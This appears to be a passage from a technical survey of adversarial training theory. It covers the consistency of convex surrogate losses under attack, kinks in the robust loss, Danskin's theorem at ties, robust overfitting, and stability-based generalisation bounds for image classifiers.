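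- A surrogate is *calibrated* if the same implication holds at each single input x, for every probability η that the label of x is +1.

Calibration is easier to check because it involves one input at a time. In ordinary classification, a continuous loss of this form is consistent if and only if it is calibrated, provided the learner may use any measurable function. A convex loss has both properties if and only if it is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope there. The logistic and hinge losses satisfy this condition, which is the main theoretical justification for using them.

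When an adversary can perturb the inputs, calibration is still necessary for consistency but no longer sufficient, because the loss at x depends on the scores throughout the neighbourhood of x, and those scores also affect the losses at other inputs.

### Why convex losses fail under attack

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, give a small example of the failure. There are two inputs, −1 and +1, and each label is equally likely at both. The attacker can move either input to the other. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%, which is the best possible. Suppose instead that the score is 0.01 at the input +1 and −0.01 at the input −1. Whatever the label, the attacker can move to the input where the score has the wrong sign, so the robust error is 100%. But with the logistic loss, the robust loss is log(1 + exp(0.01)) =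 0.698, only slightly above its minimum of log 2 = 0.693. As the scores shrink towards zero, the robust loss approaches its minimum, but the robust error stays at 100%.

Any convex loss φ behaves this way, because convexity gives ½φ(a) + ½φ(−a) ≥ φ(0). A score of 0 is therefore optimal when both labels are equally likely, and small scores of either sign are nearly optimal. This does no harm without an attacker, since either prediction is wrong half the time. But if small scores of both signs occur within the attacker's reach, the attacker can pick whichever sign is wrong for the true label, raising the error rate from one half to one.

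The negative theorems cover different classifiers and losses. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that no convex loss of the margin is calibrated for the robust error when there are two classes, the attack has an ℓ2 budget, and the classifiers are linear with weight vectors of length 1. An attack on such a classifier subtracts the budget from the margin, so the theorem also covers the worst-case losses used in robust training.

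One example illustrates the theorem with points in the plane, drawn from two clusters, after flipping the labels of the positive points in a strip near the boundary. The attack budget was 0.1, so points within 0.1 of a classifier's boundary were vulnerable. For the best classifier under the hinge loss, 10.4% of the points were vulnerable. Under the ramp loss, which resembles the hinge loss but stops growing once the margin is low enough, 1.2% were. The hinge classifier made fewer errors without an attack, but its boundary ran through a more crowded region.

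On real data, the theory was a poor guide to which loss would do badly. Bao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the handwritten digit 0 from each other digit, again with a budget of 0.1. The robust error ranged from 3.4% to 23.3% with the ramp loss, from 7.2% to 23.3% with the hinge loss and from 26.3% to 32.1% with the logistic loss. The theorem rules out both the hinge and logistic losses, but the hinge loss had nearly as low an error as the ramp loss on most pairs of digits, while the logistic loss had a much higher error on nearly all of them.

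Awasthi and colleagues extended the negative result to networks with one hidden layer. They proved that the worst-case version of a convex, non-increasing φ, which is the kind of loss that robust training minimises, is not calibrated for these networks. They also showed that a calibrated loss need not be consistent. For linear classifiers with a weight vector of length 1, no continuous loss of the margin, convex or not, is consistent for every distribution. This refuted a claim in the original version of the paper by Bao and colleagues, who withdrew the claim in a corrigendum.

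One experiment shows how the restriction to linear classifiers contributes to the gap between the trained loss and the robust error. The data lay on two line segments that a linear classifier can separate with zero robust error, but minimising the hinge, ramp, sigmoid or logistic loss gave classifiers with robust errors between 7.0% and 7.8%. The weight vector had length 1, so the learner could not lower the loss by scaling up the scores. The lowest achievable losses were between 0.35 and 0.81, so using them as upper bounds on the robust error could not come close to ruling out an error of 7%.

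Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, removed the restriction on the classifier, allowing any measurable function. They proved that no convex loss of the margin is then calibrated under attack, so none is consistent for every distribution. They also criticised the definition of error in the two earlier papers, which counts a score of exactly 0 as wrong for both labels. Under that definition, convex losses fail even without an attacker, because when an input is equally likely to have either label, the optimal score is 0, which always counts as an error. Meunier and colleagues instead treat a score of 0 as the answer +1, and convex losses still fail under attack.

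Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) then found the exact condition in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Under mild assumptions on φ, a surrogate is consistent under attack for every distribution if and only if some score a satisfies ½φ(a) + ½φ(−a) < φ(0). In other words, when both labels are equally likely, some score that favours one label must have a lower average loss than a score of 0, which favours neither. The ρ-margin loss, for example, meets this condition. It is 1 for margins below 0, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays at 0 after that. When both labels are equally likely, its average is 1 at a score of 0 and ½ at large scores of either sign.

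The ρ-margin loss has the right minimisers, but it is hard to minimise because it is constant wherever the margin is negative. An example that the network gets wrong under attack therefore contributes no gradient, which is the same defect that made the 0-1 loss unusable. A shifted sigmoid loss also has the right minimisers, and its gradient is never exactly zero, but it approaches zero for badly misclassified examples. Convex losses give useful gradients but are not guaranteed to have the right minimisers for every distribution.

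### When convex losses still work

A loss that is not consistent for every distribution may still be consistent for the data at hand. Meunier and colleagues proved that if the lowest possible robust error is zero, every loss that is calibrated in the ordinary sense is consistent under attack. This theorem applies to the logistic and hinge losses, provided the learner can use any measurable function. It may well apply to photographs attacked with small budgets, if photographs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart. The segments experiment does not contradict the theorem, because its learner could use only linear classifiers with weights of length 1.

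Some label noise is also tolerable. Bao and colleagues showed that for linear classifiers the hinge loss is calibrated if the probability of the label +1 stays at least some fixed distance from ½ at every input. The logistic loss needs a minimum distance that depends on the budget, so with a budget of 0.1 the probability must avoid the range from 0.475 to 0.525.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a sharper criterion for data that have a probability density and a learner that may use any measurable function. Under these conditions, the usual convex losses are consistent for a distribution if and only if the best robust classifier is essentially unique. This means that, for any two best classifiers, every classifier that matches them wherever they agree is also a best one. In the two-point example, "always +1" and "always −1" are both best, but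 the classifier that splits the inputs between them has twice their error, so uniqueness fails.

An equivalent condition concerns the optimal attack, which moves the data so that even the best classifier makes as many errors as possible. Convex losses are consistent if, under some optimal attack, the points where both labels are equally likely have total probability zero. They fail, for example, when two equally common classes have the same shape and their centres are no more than 2ε apart. The attacker can then move the classes exactly on top of each other, which makes both labels equally likely at every point. But no classifier could get below a robust error of 50% on such data, so the example supports Frank's view that the known failures are atypical.

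Frank also proves the first bounds on how fast the robust error converges for the losses most common in adversarial training. If the label probabilities under the optimal attack stay at least a fixed distance from ½, the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess robust loss, where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value.

Li and Telgarsky defend convex losses for all two-class distributions by changing the classifier after training. The classifier answers +1 whenever the score is at least a suitable threshold t, rather than 0. In the two-point example, a threshold of 0.02 makes every answer −1 and lowers the robust error from 100% to 50%, the best possible.

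The proof writes the robust convex loss as an integral over all thresholds t. At each threshold, the integrand is a robust error that weights the two kinds of mistake differently, though almost equally when t is near 0. If the integral is close to its minimum, the robust error can be far from optimal only on a small set of thresholds. In the example, the scores of ±0.01 fail only for thresholds between −0.01 and 0.01. A classifier's robust error may therefore be far from optimal at t = 0, but it must be close to optimal at some threshold nearby.

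For the logistic loss, the theorem bounds the excess robust error at the best threshold by about 1.22 times the square root of the excess robust loss. This guarantees a robust error within one percentage point of the best possible only when the robust loss is within about 0.00007 of its minimum over all measurable functions, and there is no obvious way to certify that for a trained network. Li and Telgarsky prove that training can approach this minimum, but only for an idealised procedure with an exact attack, which the later discussion of non-convexity covers.

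The threshold result shows that changing only the threshold after training repairs the inconsistency of convex losses in two-class problems. Finding the right threshold still requires estimating the robust error at several thresholds on held-out data, with attacks that may miss errors. Li and Telgarsky leave the case of three or more classes open, and in that case an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can also overlook an error. Neither gap between the robust loss and the robust error therefore has a complete theoretical repair for standard benchmarks such as CIFAR-10.

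## Non-smoothness: how taking the worst case creates kinks in the loss

Replacing the 0-1 loss with cross-entropy removes the jumps from the training objective, but the robust loss can still have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly and there is no gradient. Non-smoothness in robust training has three sources:

- *The 0-1 loss.* Its jumps make the min-max problem that Robey and colleagues start from discontinuous, but a surrogate loss removes them.
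- *ReLU units.* Most networks use hidden units that compute max(0, z), called rectified linear units or ReLUs, which have a kink at z = 0. Ordinary training has these kinks too, and smooth units such as tanh remove them.
- *The maximum over perturbations.* The larger of two smooth functions usually has a kink where they cross. For example, |u| is the larger of u and −u. Neither a smooth loss nor smooth units remove this source.

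Only the maximum is specific to robust training.

### A smooth loss with a kink in its worst case

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect of taking the maximum with a model that has one weight θ, one input x and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which is smooth in θ. At x = 1, ordinary training keeps lowering θ, and the loss approaches zero.

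An attacker with budget ε can move the input anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The loss rises with θx, so the attacker picks 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. At θ = 0 every input gives the same loss, log 2, but the slope of the loss in θ is half the input. The robust loss therefore has slope (1 − ε)/2 just left of zero and (1 + ε)/2 just right of it.

| Budget ε | Slope to the left of θ = 0 | Slope to the right | Effect on training |
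|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | θ keeps falling |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | θ keeps falling, but more slowly once it is negative |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | θ = 0 is the minimum |

With a budget of 1.2, the attacker can change the sign of the input, because the allowed interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2. The best weight is then zero, so the classifier gives the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with three or more classes, where setting all the weights to zero minimises the robust loss above some budget.

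When ε = 1.2, the slope never gets close to zero. It is −0.1 or steeper everywhere left of the minimum and at least 1.1 everywhere to the right. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 therefore ends up in a cycle. One step from the right moves θ down by about 0.11, and about eleven steps of 0.01 bring it back. Throughout this cycle, θ stays within about 0.11 of the minimum and the robust loss stays within about 0.01 of its lowest value, so the loss can be nearly optimal even when the gradient does not approach zero.

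### Why the gradients need not vanish

For general models, Liu and colleagues assume that the loss on a single input is well behaved. It changes at a bounded rate when the weights change. Its gradient with respect to the weights changes at a rate of at most L_θθ when the weights change, and at most L_θx when the input changes. They prove that the robust loss R is then still Lipschitz, but that its gradient satisfies only

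‖∇R(θ₁) − ∇R(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θx.

At a kink, ∇R stands for any subgradient. The bound comes from changing the weights and the attacked input one at a time. Changing the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ while keeping the attacked input fixed changes the gradient by at most L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Replacing the attacked input with the worst one for θ₂ then changes the gradient by at most 2εL_θx, because both attacked inputs lie within ε of the original and so are at most 2ε apart.

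This extra term does not shrink when θ₁ and θ₂ are close together. In the one-weight example, the gradient near θ = 0 changes with the input at a rate of ½, so the extra term is 2ε × ½ = ε, which equals the jump in the slope.

The descent lemma then gains an extra term as well. Writing c for 2εL_θx and L for L_θθ, it becomes

R(v) ≤ R(u) + ∇R(u)·(v − u) + (L/2)‖v − u‖² + c‖v − u‖.

A gradient step of size α from u, where the gradient is g, lowers R by at least α‖g‖ × ((1 − αL/2)‖g‖ − c). For small α, this bound guarantees progress only if ‖g‖ is larger than about c.

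Liu and colleagues prove a corresponding result for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples. For a suitable constant step size and a long enough run, the probability that the gradient is larger than γεL_θx is below 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), for any γ of at least 2. This bound is 1 at γ = 2, which is uninformative, but falls to one third at γ = 4 and about 5% at γ = 10. They conclude that the gradients do not vanish in adversarial training. An upper bound on the gradient's size cannot establish this, although the one-weight example shows that gradients can fail to vanish.

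### Experiments on the loss landscape

Liu and colleagues then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, a larger budget made the batch gradients smaller during the first 2,000 updates, and the weights stayed near their starting point for longer. During the last 2,000 updates, however, larger budgets gave larger gradients, while the gradients in ordinary training were almost zero. In narrow ReLU networks trained with large budgets, every unit in some layer sometimes output zero for every training example, which left a constant classifier that gradient steps could not repair.

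Sampling noise could also explain the large final gradients, because Liu and colleagues measured them on batches. A network that fits every training example has small gradients on every batch, but a network that still makes errors under attack does not, even if its average gradient is zero. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* also reports that gradients are larger and vary more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. It attributes slow progress to this variance, which would slow SGD even if the loss had no kinks.

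Liu and colleagues also measured the curvature of the robust loss around the trained weights, using the largest eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives, and found that it rose steadily with the budget. In another test, they moved the trained weights a short distance in two opposite directions and compared the resulting attacks. The attacks stayed nearly the same along a random direction but differed much more along the direction of highest curvature, where the robust error also rose sharply. One would expect this if abrupt changes in the attack cause the sharp bends, but the attacks came from PGD, which can also switch between local maxima when the true worst case has not moved.

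As a remedy, they increased the budget gradually from zero during training, along either a cosine curve or a straight line. The table shows the percentage of test images misclassified under a 100-step APGD attack on the cross-entropy. For the rows marked "restarts", they periodically reset the learning rate and combined three networks saved during training into the final classifier.

| Data and network | Constant budget | Cosine increase | Linear increase |
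|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, ε = 0.4 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, ε = 8/255 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, restarts | 55.5 | 54.4 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, ε = 8/255 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 55.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, restarts | 50.3 | 49.7 | 49.7 |

Increasing the budget gradually lowered the error by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. For ResNet18, the restarts and the combination of three networks had a much larger effect, about 7 points at a constant budget. The gradual increase cannot remove kinks from the final objective, because training ends with the full budget. Its benefit more likely comes from moving the weights out of their poor starting region while the budget is small.

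### When smoothness returns

*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* objects that Liu and colleagues' bound does not account for how the attack depends on the weights. Their derivation allows the attacked input to move by 2ε even when the weights barely change. If it instead moves by at most C‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ for some constant C, the extra term becomes C L_θx‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. This term shrinks with the distance between the weights, so the robust loss is smooth with constant L_θθ + C L_θx.

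Whether such a C exists depends on the model and the budget:

- *Linear classifier, ℓ2 budget.* The worst perturbation has length ε and points along the weight vector or directly against it, depending on the label. It therefore turns gradually as the weights change. If the weight vector has length at least r, then C = ε/r, so the only kink is at w = 0.
- *Linear classifier, ℓ∞ budget.* The worst perturbation jumps when a weight changes sign, so no C is valid across the kinks in ‖w‖₁ described earlier.
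- *Network, worst perturbation strictly inside the budget.* If the loss curves downwards around this perturbation at a rate of at least c in every direction, then C = L_θx/c for small changes in the weights.
- *Network, worst perturbation on the edge of an ℓ2 budget.* The same formula holds locally, but c now measures the curvature of the loss and the edge of the ball together.

The proof does not extend to perturbations on the boundary of an ℓ∞ budget, because the ℓ∞ norm is not twice differentiable. The loss can still be smooth there if the worst-case perturbation is unique and the loss gradient points outwards in every coordinate. Small changes in the weights then leave that perturbation unchanged, so C is zero locally.

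Many defences try to make the loss flatter around each input. This lowers c and, if L_θx stays the same, raises C = L_θx/c, the bound on how sharply the robust loss can bend. The paper suggests this may help explain why adversarial training is hard. But flattening the loss may also lower L_θx, so a smaller c does not by itself mean a less smooth robust loss.

All the results for networks are local, meaning that they follow one maximum of the loss as the weights change, and the paper acknowledges that the attack may switch to a different maximum. In the one-weight example with ε = 1.2, the worst input jumps from −0.2 to 2.2 as θ passes through zero. Under the conditions above, the robust loss is smooth while a single perturbation remains clearly the worst, and kinks can appear where two or more tie.

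The same paper tests whether smoothing the loss helps. It uses EntropySGD, which replaces the loss at each setting of the weights with a kind of average over nearby settings, and proves that this averaged loss is smooth on any bounded set of weights, even where the original has kinks. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.0% to 49.2%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.1% to 59.1%. However, on CIFAR-10 EntropySGD lowered robust accuracy on the training images while raising it on the test images, so at least part of the gain came from less overfitting rather than better minimisation.

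### Danskin's theorem when perturbations tie

Danskin's theorem describes exactly what happens at a tie. Write R(θ) for the robust loss on one example. The conditions given earlier still apply, with a gradient that is continuous in the weights and the perturbation together, but the worst perturbation need not be unique. R then has a slope in every direction h, given by

R′(θ; h) = max h·∇_θℓ(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all perturbations δ that are worst for θ.

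If several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the one whose loss rises fastest along a direction h determines the slope of the robust loss in that direction. Moving along h therefore lowers the robust loss to first order only if it lowers the loss under every tied perturbation.

Informal statements of the theorem often omit the case where several maximisers tie. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, for instance, equates the gradient of the maximum with the gradient at a maximiser without requiring the maximiser to be unique.

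Ties also explain the error in the corollary of Mądry and colleagues, which states that the robust loss falls along −g for any nonzero gradient g at a worst perturbation. Their proof sets h = g in the theorem, where the maximum is then at least g·g = ‖g‖². This correctly shows that the robust loss rises along +g, but not that it falls along −g. A differentiable function that rises in one direction falls in the opposite one, but at a kink a function can rise in both, as |u| does at zero.

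Suppose there are two weights, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss at the current weights. The losses under these perturbations have gradients (1, 1) and (−2, 1) and, for simplicity, are linear in the weights. A step of 0.1 against (1, 1) changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.1). The loss under the first perturbation falls by 0.2, but the loss under the second rises by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the robust loss rises by 0.1. A shorter step also raises it, by proportionally less. A step of 0.1 against (−2, 1) also raises the robust loss by 0.1. Yet a step of 0.1 along (0, −1) lowers both losses by 0.1, so the current weights are not a minimum.

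Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, refuted the corollary with a counterexample and showed that the robust loss can rise whatever the learning rate. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, gives a simple case in his lecture slides on the work of Robey and colleagues. The loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is |θ|. At its minimum, θ = 0, every perturbation gives the same loss, and the corollary fails as it did in the squared-distance game.

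### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues propose a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* describes DDi as computing the gradient with respect to the network's weights for each of several attacks, then looking for the weighted average of these gradients, with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1, that gives the steepest descent.

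In the two-weight example, giving a share λ to the gradient (1, 1) and 1 − λ to (−2, 1) produces the average (3λ − 2, 1). The steepest descent direction is opposite to the shortest such average, which is (0, 1), at λ = 2/3. The step is therefore along (0, −1), which lowers both losses. If the shortest average is zero, no direction lowers the robust loss to first order, and the weights are at a stationary point. This happens in Cevher's example, where the gradients 1 and −1 average to zero.

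On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. The networks in these experiments had smooth hidden units and no batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each unit's output using averages over the current batch. The researchers acknowledge that PGD training of networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation still performs better, and that current theory cannot explain why.

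This limitation matters because ReLUs and batch normalisation are standard in practice. Both also violate assumptions behind the method, because ReLUs make the gradient discontinuous and batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of the others in its batch. The experiments therefore support DDi in the setting the theorem covers, but they do not show that bad directions at ties are what limits standard adversarial training.

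### Do ties matter in practice?

Exact ties that create a kink are rare, because a Lipschitz function has a gradient at almost every point. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore land on a kink with probability zero. Mądry and colleagues make a similar argument for ignoring the kinks that ReLUs create.

But minimisation tends to lead towards ties. Lowering the highest loss eventually brings it level with the next highest, and in the one-weight example with ε = 1.2 the minimum is at a kink. A step that starts near a tie can also raise the robust loss by crossing the kink. Suppose that in the two-weight example the loss under the second perturbation starts 0.05 below the loss under the first. A step of size 0.1 against (1, 1) then raises the robust loss by 0.05, while any step size below 0.05 lowers it.

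Near-ties appear to be common. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images, and the final losses for each image were close together. The perturbations were far apart, typically at nearly right angles, and the loss dipped between them. Cevher's slides show the same pattern, with a heading that describes optimised perturbations as "typically not unique".

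These measurements do not show that the ties are harmful. A small step against one gradient g₁ raises the loss under another perturbation, with gradient g₂, only if g₁·g₂ is negative, as in the two-weight example, where the product is −1. Two distant perturbations of an image with similar losses may still have similar weight gradients, so a small step against either gradient would lower the loss under both.

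Repeating the attack at each step also limits the damage from a bad step. In the two-weight example, training could start at (0, 0), where the robust loss is 0, and take steps of size 0.1, each against the gradient for the current worst perturbation. The first step raises the robust loss to 0.1. The other perturbation is now the worst, and a step against its gradient lowers the loss to −0.1. The next step lowers it to −0.3, and the two perturbations are tied again. Every three steps lower the robust loss by 0.3, although one of them raises it. This may partly explain why Mądry and colleagues saw the training loss on attacked examples fall steadily even though their corollary is false.

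### Convergence without descent at every step

Subgradient methods allow proofs about such behaviour because they do not need every step to lower the loss. The simplest case is a loss that is convex in the weights. The robust loss is then convex too, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the corresponding form of Danskin's theorem, that the subgradients of the robust loss are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at the worst perturbations. The gradient at any one worst perturbation is therefore a valid subgradient, even when several perturbations tie for worst. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) uses this fact to train groups of connected learners.

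If g is a subgradient at θ and θ* is a minimum, convexity gives g·(θ − θ*) ≥ R(θ) − R(θ*). The right-hand side is positive unless θ is also a minimum, so a short enough step against g brings the weights closer to θ*, even if it raises the loss. This is how subgradient methods converge at a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps for convex Lipschitz functions.

Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, but weak convexity can take convexity's place. A function is weakly convex if adding a large enough multiple of the squared norm makes it convex. Suppose that, for every fixed perturbation, the loss is smooth in the weights with constant L. Then it cannot curve downwards faster than L, so adding (L/2)‖θ‖² makes it convex. The added term is the same for every perturbation, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so R(θ) + (L/2)‖θ‖² is convex and R is weakly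 convex. Any kinks the maximum adds therefore bend upwards, like the kink in |u|.

Because the gradient need not shrink near a kink, the proof needs another measure of progress. For any weights θ, let û be the point u that minimises R(u) + L‖u − θ‖². Call this minimum value E(θ), and let d be the distance from θ to û. The robust loss has a subgradient of size 2Ld at û. If d is small, θ is therefore close to a point that is nearly stationary. A standard argument shows that d becomes small:

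1. Let g be the gradient at an exact worst perturbation for θ, and assume that such gradients never exceed M in size. The next weights are θ − αg.
2. Weak convexity and the definition of û together give g·(θ − û) ≥ Ld². The step therefore moves in the general direction of û.
3. Using û as a candidate in the definition of E at the new weights shows that E falls by at least 2αL²d² − α²LM².
4. Over K + 1 steps, E can fall by at most Δ, the gap between its starting value and the lowest value of R. The average of d² is therefore at most Δ/(2αL²(K + 1)) + αM²/(2L).

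With a fixed step size, the last term does not shrink however long training lasts, which fits the permanent cycle in the one-weight example. If α is proportional to 1/√(K + 1), both terms shrink like 1/√(K + 1), so d itself shrinks like the fourth root of 1/K. To guarantee a subgradient at û that is ten times smaller, training needs about 10,000 times as many steps. Gradient descent on a smooth function needs only about 100 times as many steps to guarantee the same reduction in the gradient.

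This guarantee requires exact worst-case perturbations, which attacks on deep networks may not find, and a loss that is smooth in the weights. Networks with smooth units such as tanh meet the smoothness condition if their weights stay in a bounded region. ReLU networks generally do not, because a ReLU with a negative output weight can create a kink that bends downwards. For example, the slope of −max(0, θ) drops from 0 to −1 at θ = 0, and adding a multiple of θ² cannot make the function convex. Such kinks also occur in ordinary training. For networks with smooth units, the kinks from the maximum weaken the guaranteed rate but do not prevent a proof that training approaches stationary points.

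## What non-smoothness does to guarantees on unseen data

A proof that training approaches a stationary point of the robust loss concerns only the training examples. Users need a network that resists attacks on new inputs, and in adversarial training the two goals can conflict. Late in training, the robust error on unseen data often rises while the robust error on the training data keeps falling. This is called robust overfitting, and some theorists attribute it to the kinks described in the previous section.

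### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed this effect by continuing adversarial training long after test performance had peaked. On CIFAR-10 they trained against a ten-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, cutting the learning rate (the step size of the weight updates) after 100 and 150 passes through the data. The robust error on test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust loss on the training images was still falling. They found the same pattern on other datasets.

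| Data | ℓ∞ budget | Lowest robust test error (%) | Robust test error at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

Ordinary training of deep networks rarely behaves like this, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can afford.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose when to stop, and got a robust error of 46.9% with an 18-layer network. Choosing the best moment in hindsight would have given 46.7%. Penalties on large weights, masking out part of each image and blending pairs of images all gave worse results at the end of training, between 48.8% and 55.2%. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 additional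 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the error fluctuated a lot but showed no severe overfitting, and its lowest value was 40.2%.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still finds the problem on CIFAR-10, where it is severe at a budget of 8/255 and much milder at 2/255. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) describes adversarial training as more sensitive to training time and early stopping than ordinary training is. Researchers have not agreed on a cause. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists explanations based on particular subsets of adversarial examples, the expressive power of networks and the dynamics of training.

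### Uniform stability

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's loss on unseen data and its loss on the training data. One way to bound it is to measure how much the trained model depends on any single training example. A training algorithm is *uniformly stable* with constant s if replacing any one of its n training examples changes the trained model's expected loss on any input by at most s, where the expectation is over the algorithm's random choices. In robust training, this loss is the robust loss.

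Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, include a short proof that the average generalisation gap is at most s. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on n random examples and measure its loss on example i. Averaged over i, this is the training loss.
2. Replace example i with a fresh one from the same source and train a second model. The original example i is unseen data for this model, so the model's average loss on it is the test loss.
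3. The two datasets differ in one example, so the two losses differ by at most s on average.

### Where the proof uses smoothness

Hardt and colleagues find s for SGD by comparing two runs on datasets that differ in one example. Both runs start from the same weights and draw examples in the same order. As before, M bounds the size of the gradients, L is the smoothness constant and α is the step size. Suppose first that the loss is convex in the weights.

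- With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most αM, so the distance between their weights grows by at most 2αM.
- Otherwise, both runs take a gradient step on the same function. If that function is smooth and α is at most 2/L, the distance does not grow at all.

After T steps the expected distance is therefore at most 2αMT/n. The loss changes by at most M times the distance, so s is at most 2M²αT/n.

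The second case is where smoothness matters. If the runs are at u and v, with gradients g and h, the squared distance after the step is

‖u − v‖² − 2α(g − h)·(u − v) + α²‖g − h‖².

For a smooth convex function, (g − h)·(u − v) ≥ ‖g − h‖²/L, so the middle term outweighs the last one. This inequality fails at a kink, because the gradients at u and v can differ by a fixed amount even when u and v are almost equal.

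The one-weight model with a budget of 1.2 shows the effect. Two runs, one at θ = 0.001 and the other at θ = −0.001, each take a step on the same example with a step size of 0.1. The slopes are about 1.1 and −0.1, so the runs move to −0.109 and 0.009. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.118 in that single step.

*Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) bounds the distance that such steps can create between u and v. Convexity alone guarantees that (g − h)·(u − v) is not negative, so each step adds at most α²‖g − h‖², which is at most 4α²M², to the squared distance. After T steps on shared examples, the distance is at most 2αM√T.

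That bound holds for any kinks, however mild, so it does not depend on the attacker's budget. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) instead used the inequality of Liu and colleagues, in which the gradients differ by at most L‖u − v‖ + c, where c = 2εL_θx. They proved that a step on a shared example then increases the distance by at most αc. Since this can happen at almost every step, not just at one step in n, the bound gains a term McαT.

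The table compares the three bounds for losses that are convex in the weights. The illustrative numbers use M = 1, α = 0.001 and c = 0.001. The second line for adversarial training doubles the budget, so c = 0.002. The basic case has 50,000 examples, as CIFAR-10 does, and 500,000 steps of one example each.

| Loss | Bound on the generalisation gap | Basic case | Ten times the data | Ten times the steps |
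|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth (Hardt and colleagues) | 2M²αT/n | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Any Lipschitz loss, examples in a fixed order (Bassily and colleagues) | 2M²α√T + 4M²αT/n | 1.45 | 1.42 | 4.87 |
| Robust loss (Xiao and colleagues, 2022) | McαT + 2M²αT/n | 0.52 | 0.50 | 5.2 |
| Robust loss, double budget | McαT + 2M²αT/n | 1.02 | 1.00 | 10.2 |

With the number of steps fixed, ten times as much data cuts the bound for smooth losses tenfold but barely changes the others. The bound for robust losses returns to the smooth bound as the budget shrinks to zero. But when training runs for many steps, it exceeds the bound for arbitrary Lipschitz losses, which suggests that it is loose, because it relies on stronger assumptions about the loss.

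Combining the two arguments gives a tighter bound in the convex case. A lemma in the 2022 paper implies that (g − h)·(u − v) is at least (‖g − h‖ − c)²/L when the gradients differ by more than c, so a step on a shared example adds at most 2α²c² to the squared distance if α is at most 1/L. Because these additions accumulate in the squared distance, the extra term becomes √2·Mcα√T instead of McαT. In the basic case it falls from 0.5 to 0.001. The term still does not shrink with more data, but kinks of this size no longer make much difference.

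This improvement relies on convexity, which neural network losses lack. Without convexity, even a step on a smooth loss can multiply the distance by 1 + αL, so Hardt and colleagues need step sizes that shrink like 1/t, where t is the step number. Their bound then grows like T^q/n for some q below 1. The corresponding bound for adversarial training again has a term that grows with the budget and the number of steps but does not shrink as n grows.

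Later work has kept this dependence on the budget. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) takes the data distribution into account, and *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) extends the analysis to groups of connected learners. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) instead studies a different algorithm, which updates the perturbations and the weights simultaneously and needs less computation. Its bounds suggest that this algorithm may have a smaller generalization gap than standard adversarial training.

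### An algorithm without the extra term

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, designed a method whose stability bound has no such term. Their method, ME-A, keeps two sets of weights, the working weights w and an anchor u, and repeats two steps:

1. Hold u fixed and run a standard method such as SGD on R(w) + (p/2)‖w − u‖², where R is the robust loss.
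2. Move u part of the way towards w.

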